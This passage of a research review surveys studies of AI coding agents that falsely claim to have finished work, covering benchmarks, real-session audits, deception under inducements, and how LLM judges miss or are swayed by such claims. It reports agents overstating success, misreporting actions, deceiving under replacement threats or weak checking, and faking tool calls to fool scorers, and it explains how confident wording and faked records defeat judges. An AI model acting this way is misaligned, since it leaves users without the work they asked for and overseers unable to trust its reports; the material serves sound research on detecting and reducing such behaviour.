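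Assuming agents admitted gaps only when they had left files untouched, 988 of the 1,140 reports admitted no gap, and 622 of those (63%) followed an incomplete review. These counts suggest that a well-informed rater who sees no admitted gap in a report on these tasks should put the probability of an incomplete review at about 0.63, which is probably higher than most readers would guess. This probability corresponds to p_H in the earlier CUDA example, the rater's suspicion that a quiet log hid a failure.

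The benchmark probably misses some false claims, because the judge doesn't count it as overclaiming when an agent touches every file, reads only part of the contents and says it read everything in full. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines unique to those files. But the researchers chose large collections with nested folders because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore describe long, demanding reviews, and Smyth and colleagues warn against applying them to all agent tasks.

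### What the false claims conceal

Each task contains between one and four planted defects that a careful reviewer should report. Smyth and colleagues counted how many the agents missed:

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 76.8% |

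Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claim itself doesn't explain the difference. What the agents read explains much more, since they reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the lines needed to identify them and 1.8% when they hadn't. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and the proof review had more admissions and harder-to-spot defects. But unlike an admission, a false claim gives the reader no reason to check the files again.

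Dividing the work among subagents makes reviews more complete but doesn't make the reports on incomplete reviews less misleading. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the share of runs that touched every file. When reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was clearly higher than when they worked alone. For the GPT models, it was near 100% either way.

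A main agent that uses subagents relies partly on what they report about their work, much as a rater relies on a final report. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The experiment doesn't establish how many of the false claims arose this way.

### Unfaithful claims in real coding sessions

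Yang and colleagues measured how often agents' reports contain false or unsupported claims in ordinary work. They drew random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and took one report from each. One author compared each of the 435 reports with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of those reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

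A claim is unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes further than they support. This category is broader than overclaims, which include only claims that the agent's own record contradicts. If the relevant records were missing, the annotators left the claim unresolved and didn't count it as unfaithful.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues studied a separate group of 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted them into four categories:

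| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent wrote "Done" after pushing code to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a check on an older one |

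The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

Agents that overstate their success have usually done real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the pull request the user cared about was tracking a branch in another repository. In another session, an agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client and assured the user that the full program would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it. A grader that looked only at the test results would have found nothing wrong in either case.

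The category shares may not hold for claims that nobody challenges. A user who restarts a program and sees it crash will notice that the agent overstated its success, but may never discover that the agent's explanation of an old bug was wrong.

In the cases the researchers traced, correcting a false report took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the time the user spent reading, testing or typing.

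### A detector that reads the trajectory

Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the trajectory before it, but nothing the user said afterwards. It picks out claims that can be checked, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

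Across 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports, the two methods performed as follows:

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Same model, simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% |

A judge with the trajectory can therefore still miss two in five unfaithful claims if its developers don't tell it what to compare. One agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this mismatch, which the baseline had missed. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a particular file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, even though that command normally creates it.

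Some of FaithDetector's advantage may come from its instructions, which the same team wrote using the idea of faithfulness that guided the labels. Its accuracy against another group's annotations could be lower. The published scores also imply that roughly a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful, compared with 37% of whole reports. A report with many claims has more chances to contain an unfaithful one.

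### Why the figures range from 2% to 80%

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to an agent. They found 16,118, of which 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Typically, the agent claimed that a feature, test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

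Transluce's study counts only severe overselling. Zhang calls overselling severe if it was blatant and persistent, if the transcript showed malicious intent, or if the agent's actions had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production. An LLM judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own engineering work.

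| Study | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete file reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | All file reviews with a misleading report about coverage | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections that involved a self-report | 22.6% |
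| Zhang | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Transluce sessions with severe overselling | 0.1% |

The OverclaimBench result is 80.4% if complete reviews are excluded from the denominator and 54.6% if they are included. The choice of denominator matters even more for Tang and colleagues, whose 22.6% is the share of objections that concerned self-reports and doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report. Their totals imply about 3,640 such objections, so at most about 18% of sessions had one.

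Both studies drew on SWE-chat, so most of the gap between Yang and colleagues' 37% and Zhang's 2% comes from how serious a misstatement had to be to count. A miscounted to-do list is enough to make a report unfaithful in Yang and colleagues' study, but is very unlikely to count as severe overselling in Zhang's. Zhang also refined the judge specifically to avoid false alarms in severe cases.

How often reports misstate the work also depends on the kind of work. File reviews are long and repetitive, and an agent can skip part of one without causing a visible error. In ordinary coding sessions, many tasks are short and a failed build quickly exposes a false claim. Transluce's engineers saw far less severe overselling than the developers in SWE-chat. They may have used different models, set different tasks or supervised their agents more closely, and the published rates can't separate these explanations.

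Finally, Tang and colleagues counted only problems that developers objected to in the conversation, so their data omit any that a developer quietly fixed or never discovered. Yang and colleagues' annotators checked reports whether or not the user had complained. They looked at only one report per session and found unfaithful claims in 37% of them, while developers objected in at most 18% of Tang and colleagues' sessions. The samples differ, and a developer may not bother to object to a small error, but the gap suggests that many false claims go unchallenged.

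### False claims and honest mistakes

None of these percentages measures how often an agent knew that its report was wrong. The record contradicts both the report from the agent that deleted a test and the report from the agent that pushed code to the wrong repository. Only the first case includes evidence that the agent knew the facts, because it mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning. The other agent may have believed that it had delivered the work.

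Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, try to rule out ignorance as the reason for a false report by giving the agent the relevant facts. For example, if a tool returns a message that a requested file doesn't exist and the agent then reports a successful download, it can't have lacked the information. The benchmark includes tasks from 28 professional fields, such as clinical trials and financial compliance, and each task allows an honest response, such as pausing the work or escalating it for review.

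Each of the 1,532 tasks comes in two versions with the same facts and tools. The neutral version sets an ordinary task. The induced version adds a reason or an opening to deceive, such as a threat of replacement, a reward for a good result, weak checking, or conflicting instructions. Across nine models, the deception rates were:

| Type of task | Neutral: average (range) | Induced: average (range) |
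|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 9.8% (2.2–23.8%) | 51.3% (27.1–80.6%) |
| Coding | 9.7% (1.6–22.2%) | 37.3% (10.7–68.1%) |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31.3% (1.5–58.3%) | 87.0% (47.8–99.6%) |

Agents sometimes misstate facts they have been given, even under neutral instructions. An agent that rarely deceives in the neutral version may still deceive often in the induced one. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3.1% of the neutral long tasks and 99.6% of the induced ones.

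The weak-checking condition most closely resembles rating an agent by its final report alone. In one example, a system checks that the required attachments are present but relies on the agent's statement about whether it reviewed them. In the tool-use tasks, weak checking raised the deception rate for every model, although offering a reward had the largest effect on eight of the nine. Adding more inducements doesn't always produce more deception. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of a set of tasks that offered a reward, but in only 19.3% when the researchers also added pressure, conflicting instructions and weak checking. Its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, perhaps because the manipulation had become obvious.

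An agent may overlook a fact it was given. In a long task with several updates, it might miss an earlier one and repeat an outdated figure, so the high rates for long tasks may partly reflect inattention. Xu and colleagues rely on an LLM judge to tell the difference, and its verdicts matched the combined verdicts of human annotators on 97 of 100 samples.

The same uncertainty applies to OverclaimBench. An agent's context shows which files it touched, but the agent may not have checked it before writing its report. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by leaving it out of their definition of an overclaim, as Lang and colleagues do for deceptive inflation.

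### Are false completion claims becoming rarer?

Anthropic's own tests suggest a large improvement. In one, a model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, Opus 4.8 3.7% and Fable 5 4.6%, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency's analysis of the June system card for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, describes the new model as less likely than previous ones to falsely claim to have completed tasks. It also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more likely to follow instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

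Fable 5's figure was only 4.6% on the summarising test, but on OverclaimBench the model falsely claimed a full review in 73.6% of its incomplete runs. This may be because the summarising test shows the model the failures, while OverclaimBench requires it to identify what it didn't do. Progress on reporting visible failures may not carry over to reporting skipped work.

Lower rates in a laboratory's tests may also partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) draws on the system card for the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic analysed the model's internal activity and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's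 behaviour, so we can't tell how much it affects measured honesty.

Other organisations also report the problem, but their figures don't form a trend. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. They also cite 2026 reports by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which describe agents fabricating accomplishments or presenting them misleadingly. METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks. If that pattern holds more widely, false claims could become rarer on a fixed set of tasks without users seeing any improvement, because users give better agents harder work.

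METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents found that some agents expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Studies that check reports against trajectories assume the trajectory is accurate, so they would miss a false claim supported by a faked record.

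The only trend from real coding sessions, rather than artificial tests, comes from Tang and colleagues. They found that problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems. The increase in that share wasn't statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools. The share was higher in command-line sessions (26.7%) than in editor sessions (20.4%), and command-line sessions became more common later in the period, so the changing mix may explain much of the increase.

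False reports can also become less common while their share of all objections grows, if total objections fall. If objections fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share involving self-reports rose from 20% to 25%, objections to self-reports would fall from 2 to 1.25 per 100 messages. But developers who use command-line tools tend to delegate larger pieces of work, so fewer problems per message doesn't necessarily mean fewer per task.

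A model can also leave work unfinished without misreporting it. In its guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic warns that the model sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task, particularly at lower effort settings. In some of these cases it closes with a list of what remains, so the user can decide whether to let it continue. OverclaimBench would class a similar statement about unread files as an admission.

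## How much can a judge learn from the report alone?

A judge may learn very little about a long task from even an accurate report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with their tool records across the 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat. On average, the messages referred to 9.4% of the agents' actions.

That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so even four accurate claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. A claim to have updated every file in a folder covers at most one action, even if the agent made 30 edits.

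They also tried to measure how much a reader could recover. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each report and listed the actions it implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. The researchers scored each list against the log with F1, which is 1 if the number of actions of each type matches exactly and 0 if there is no overlap. The average was 0.20, so they conclude that a reader recovers about a fifth of the log. This score also depends on length. A reader who correctly listed four actions from a log of 59 would score 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or 0.13, close to the median of 0.14. The result shows that readers can't reconstruct the steps, but it doesn't measure whether they can tell good work from bad.

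A report that omits many of the agent's actions is a weak warning sign. Reports on code that developers later changed or removed left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than other reports did. The more an agent departed from its stated plan, the less faithfully its report followed the order of the work and the more it resembled the plan.

One part of the study failed its validation check. A language model had judged whether the log supported each claim that simple rules couldn't match. When a person coded 99 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts, the two agreed on only 56%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model rated 67% of the claims as supported and the person 36%, so the model was too lenient even though it could see the agents' actions. In one case, an agent had written "All tests pass" when its log showed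 only text searches of the test files. Because of the low agreement, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported.

### Facts that a reader can't recover

A better test of a report is whether a reader can use it to answer questions about the work. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents repair 37 real software bugs in four stages: investigate, write a fix, test it and assess the remaining risks. The agent reported to the user after each stage. A language model then extracted facts from the agent's record, such as failed attempts, decisions and risks, and turned them into 4,799 questions. A language model acting as the reader answered them from different parts of the record, and partial answers earned half credit.

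| What the reader saw | Average length (characters) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| Structured summary | 3,015 | 45.2% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record, including private reasoning | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The first row is closest to what a rater sees when given only the last message. It probably understates what a single report on a whole task would convey, because these agents had already reported on the earlier stages and didn't need to repeat that information. The structured summary scored almost twice as high at a similar length, so brevity alone doesn't explain the low score.

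Even in the 30 tasks where the final code passed hidden tests, the reader scored 57.1% from all the reports and 91.9% from the full record. In one repair to Django, a web framework, the agent discovered that some users might get a server error instead of being logged out after a password change. Its reports didn't convey this, and the reader who had only the reports couldn't identify the problem.

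Reports often mentioned the relevant event but gave too little detail. Two people examined a sample of the facts that the reader had failed to recover. After weighting, one attributed 55% of the gap to facts that the reports mentioned without enough detail and 42% to facts that they didn't mention at all. The other's figures were 59% and 34%. Adding a bare mention of the event to a report made no measurable difference to the score, but adding evidence from the record raised it by 19 points compared with adding the mention. Some of that evidence nearly revealed the answer, because the researchers had selected it knowing the answer, but the gain was still 14 points without the most obvious cases.

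Better writing helped too. When a model with the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, scores on a subset of the questions rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Telling the model which kinds of facts readers usually missed raised scores very little further.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the missing facts would matter to a model acting as supervisor. The supervisor wrote the agent's next instruction from the reports alone, then wrote it again with one extra fact. Adding a fact missing from the reports changed the instruction 72% of the time, but adding a fact the supervisor could already have known changed it 53% of the time. Much of the effect therefore came from drawing attention to any fact. In a manual check of seven new instructions, only one explicitly addressed the missing fact. The experiment suggests that omissions affect supervision, but gives little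 evidence of how often they would lead a person to a worse decision.

### False success

A judge usually needs to know whether the agent completed the task, which is a simpler matter than the details of the work. Advani calls a claim of completion a "false success" when the state of the system contradicts it, such as when an airline agent says it has issued a refund but the database contains none.

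On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. Based on phrases in the closing message, Advani classified 36% of these failures as false successes, 44% as honest failures and the rest as unclear. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change the system. The customer's ability to check may have discouraged false claims, but the telecom tasks also differ in other ways. Across models, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

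If every successful agent claimed success, these figures imply that about 7% of success claims were false. A judge who believed every claim would be right about 93% of them but would miss all the false ones.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents use simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. An agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret its language. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8% recorded "success". That figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two recorded success whenever they finished. The models were also much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

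Advani measured the judges with AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a judge that tends to get the order wrong scores below 0.5. On tau2-bench, none of the five judges scored above 0.64 with any of the several prompting methods, even though most of the prompts included the whole conversation and the agent's tool calls. Giving the judges the benchmark's own specification of the correct result didn't help.

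On AppWorld, the best AUROC was 0.54, but that doesn't show that judges mistook failures for successes. All 200 runs in that comparison had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an honest admission. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered no with equal confidence every time and scored 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, which means it tended to consider the false successes more complete than the honest failures, although it saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps.

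### Is the closing message to blame?

Confident wording has some effect of its own, since Advani's rewriting of admissions as claims of completion changed some of the judges' verdicts.

Removing the closing message made four of the five judges more accurate, but the largest gain was from 0.48 to 0.55, so the message was probably not the main cause of their errors. When the judges saw only the customer's requests and the tool output, with everything the agent had written removed, the best score was 0.61. Each comparison used about 200 runs, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

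The AppWorld result also suggests that the closing message is one of several surface cues judges use when they don't check the outcome itself. Advani suggests that the judges took long sequences of calls as a sign of completion. Length can't explain every case, because on the easiest tasks the false successes involved fewer calls than the honest failures (an average of 23, compared with 37). The honest failures also contained more repeated attempts to change something, which may have looked like trouble.

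The tau2-bench conversations contained more information than the judges used. Advani trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, and it scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. In an easier test, it did almost as well without the closing message (0.92) as with only that message (0.93). But unlike the judges, the classifier had learned from labelled examples of false success.

In a larger experiment, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) asked judges whether agents' code changes resolved real software issues, and randomly varied whether the judges also saw the agent's closing message. Seeing the message didn't detectably increase the rate at which judges accepted failed changes. But the judges could always examine the code, so the result doesn't extend to a judge that sees only the message.

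Strong judges are also rarely persuaded by unsupported assurances. The GPT-4 judge, for example, almost never preferred a fixed persuasive response. Claims attached to plausible work are harder to assess. Li found that judges accepted a larger share of failed code changes from more capable agents. In a follow-up with eight versions of the coding agent OpenHands, the rank correlation between capability and the share of failed changes accepted averaged 0.94. The judges in that test saw no closing messages, so the more capable agents' code must itself have been more convincing.

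### From the reply to the whole trajectory

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk to isolate the effect of what a judge sees. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the fault left the agent's reply unchanged. For example, the agent might issue a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible.

A judge based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because it received the same text for both. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

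The instructions also mattered. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged runs with these faults 69 percentage points more often than the matching correct runs. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. Yang and colleagues' detector showed a similar benefit from telling a judge what to compare.

Seeing the steps didn't make the model check the reply against them. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to the end of a correct reply. The step-checking judge caught one of these sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with 92% confidence.

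Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When the Qwen model itself acted as the support agent, an automatic checker found 13 faulty runs out of 60. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these, and the step-checking judge flagged 6. But the reply-only judge flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge.

Evidence from web agents suggests that showing a judge the final state helps only a little. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs labeled by experts. No judge's precision exceeded 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge approved had failed. One judge, GPT-4o mini, had a precision of 60.7% when it saw the agent's actions and reasoning but not the final page. Adding a screenshot of that page raised this to 64.5%, but adding both the screenshot and a text description of the page's structure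 raised it to only 62.1%. Judges often trusted the agent's reasoning. In one run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

Seeing more of the run made a bigger difference for phone agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested several judging methods on 931 runs with human labels. One method showed the judge only the last screen and a description of its contents, while another showed the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots from across the run.

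| Judge model | Accuracy from the last screen | Accuracy from the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 86.0% |

The two methods also used different instructions, so the wider view may not explain the whole gain. In a separate test with three screenshots per run, adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen's unchanged. So an agent's account of its own work can help a judge that also has evidence to check it against.

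### When the evidence is there but the judge doesn't use it

More evidence sometimes doesn't help a judge. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge with the full transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it also had the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

Some facts aren't in the transcript. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the examples of files, database records and live web pages, which a judge has to inspect for itself. Such checks can make a judge more accurate. On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) ran its own checks and matched the official results more often than the best LLM verifier it was compared with.

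Even a judge that checks the work can reach the right answer and then abandon it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges the full trajectory and tools for inspecting the result. They then added a sentence falsely stating that a domain expert had already determined whether the agent met the requirements. The added sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges had got right without it. In about 70% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the expert.

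An agent's report carries less authority than an expert's verdict. When Brown and colleagues inserted the sentence mid-trajectory as one of the agent's own messages, its effect fell by roughly half. On four of the five task sets, judges were also easier to persuade to fail good work than to pass bad work, which should limit the effect of an agent's self-praise. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, where false claims of success did more damage. Confident wording had a larger effect than hedged wording, so an agent may gain more from a false claim by writing "definitely" instead of "might".

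### How people compare

People also disagree about whether an agent succeeded, even after reviewing the whole run. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label some of the web runs, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of the phone runs on average. The best phone judges, at about 91% accuracy, matched the final human labels about as often as the annotators matched each other.

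Neither study measured how well people judge an agent from its closing message alone. The closest evidence is from Wen and colleagues' study, where readers working under a time limit did worse than chance when judging one trained model's arguments.

Giving people more of the record may not help much unless they can use it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who said they oversaw agents with spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. They also cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants found basic records of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface meant to help them find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

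## Is training on reports the cause of overclaiming?

Lang and colleagues' theorem shows that ratings based on a limited view can favour misleading agents, and deployed agents often misstate their work. These two facts don't prove that the ratings cause the misstatements. An agent might also overclaim because it lost track of what it had done, learned to stop early, copied the way people write up finished work, or learned to pass automatic tests by any means.

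### Apparent-success-seeking

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt mostly blames overclaiming on how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He draws on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large projects that the agents ran without supervision. On such tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished, often with a long list of completed steps, sometimes with tick marks. It tended to skip the harder parts, where nobody could immediately see whether it had succeeded.

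In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested none of the new code. The existing tests passed because they still ran the unchanged code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

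He found that agents that had claimed to be finished usually admitted they were not as soon as he asked whether they had completed all the instructions.

Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work. They did reasonably well on simple cases, but the write-ups sometimes persuaded them that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Runs that cheated could also look better to a reviewer than runs that had made more progress. A developer who used such reviews as a training reward would reinforce the cheating.

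Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that across many kinds of task, the agent tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning, and doesn't think it reflects deliberate sabotage or a single clear goal. A grader who can't easily check a task would reward an agent for skipping the part most likely to fail visibly and not mentioning that it had done so.

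Smyth and colleagues make a similar argument based on effort. On easy tasks, agents that report success have usually done the work. As tasks get harder, doing the work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it still takes little. They also cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. This is useful evidence because OpenAI, unlike outsiders, can inspect its training process.

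OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but on OverclaimBench their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. The training may not have carried over from impossible tasks to skipped work, or the graders may have been only part of the cause.

### Greenblatt's doubts and forecast

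Greenblatt describes many of his explanations as guesses. He gives agents tasks that are harder to do and to check than most people's, which probably makes the behaviour more common. He often can't tell a bad motive from a lack of ability. For example, an agent may drop a difficult requirement because it doesn't understand that this makes the result worthless. He also isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers fixed the incentives in their current training tasks.

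He gives about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that it will have almost disappeared. These forecasts are for tasks as hard for future agents as his were for Opus 4.6. He is more confident that agents will stop quitting early than that they will stop overselling. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer.

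The forecast runs until April 2027. OverclaimBench shows that newer models still mislead readers about long file reviews, but those reviews differ from Greenblatt's projects, so the results don't show whether the forecast is right.

### What the explanations predict

The explanations overlap, and more than one may be true, but each makes a prediction that sets it apart.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
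|---|---|
| Raters reward convincing reports | False claims become more common when raters see only the report |
| The agent loses track of its work | Errors go both ways, so agents also fail to claim work they did |
| Training rewards stopping early | Agents quit early even when they have to admit it |
| The agent imitates people's write-ups | False claims are common before any training on ratings |
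| Training rewards gaming automatic tests | Agents overclaim even if nobody has ever rated their reports |

### Losing track of the work

Forgetting is a natural explanation for small overclaims, but large ones are harder to explain that way. An agent that read 98 of 100 files might honestly believe it had read them all. Smyth and colleagues, however, found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Some agents in real coding sessions also clearly knew the relevant facts. Zhang describes agents that reasoned they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so.

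The admissions Greenblatt obtained show that the agent could find the gap when asked, but not that it had the gap in mind when it wrote the report. The question may also have suggested the answer. Greenblatt notes that agents sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that there is one, and one agent kept asking him where the problem was when none existed. A fairer test would be to put the same question to agents that had finished the task and count how many wrongly said they hadn't.

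OverclaimBench can't show whether reports understate the work as well as overstate it, because it puts every run that touched all the files in a single category, whether the report claimed a full review or a partial one.

### Rewards for stopping early

A developer may penalise long runs, or cut off a run that exceeds the model's context window and give it no reward. Either practice would teach an agent to finish early. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 often declared a task complete just before it ran out of context. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, five times as large as Opus 4.5's, but tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. It had plenty of space left, although it may have learned to stop early when space was tighter.

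Lack of space can't explain most of the incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The largest task, the proof review, fills 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models tested, but the other four tasks each fill 27% or less. The proof review accounts for 240 of the 1,140 runs. Even if all 240 were incomplete, the smaller tasks would still account for 534 of the 774 incomplete reviews. A learned habit of stopping early could still have played a part. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on short interactions led agents to quit while they still had turns left.

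But a reward for stopping early explains only why the work is unfinished. An agent that stops after 60 files saves the same effort whether it reports reading 60 or 100. There must be another reason it claims 100, such as a rater who would mark it down for admitting that it stopped early.

### Imitating people's write-ups

Language models first learn to write from text people wrote. People usually write a completion report after finishing the work, and these reports tend to sound confident. A model asked for such a report might therefore use the same confident wording whether or not it has finished the work.

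An observation by Smyth and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave a model a single file from the proof review, which contained a flawed proof, and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it described the flawed step in its correct, textbook form, without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one that had none. With just one file to read, the model had little to lose track of and no need to stop early. Smyth and colleagues suggest that it may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, but they don't regard this as established.

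Imitation alone can't explain why the choice of reward matters so much. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, training a model with one reward model made it vouch for its own work far more often, but training it with another didn't, even though both versions had learned from the same human text. A model may learn how to word false claims by imitation, but reward training determines how often it makes them.

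### Tests that nobody had to rate

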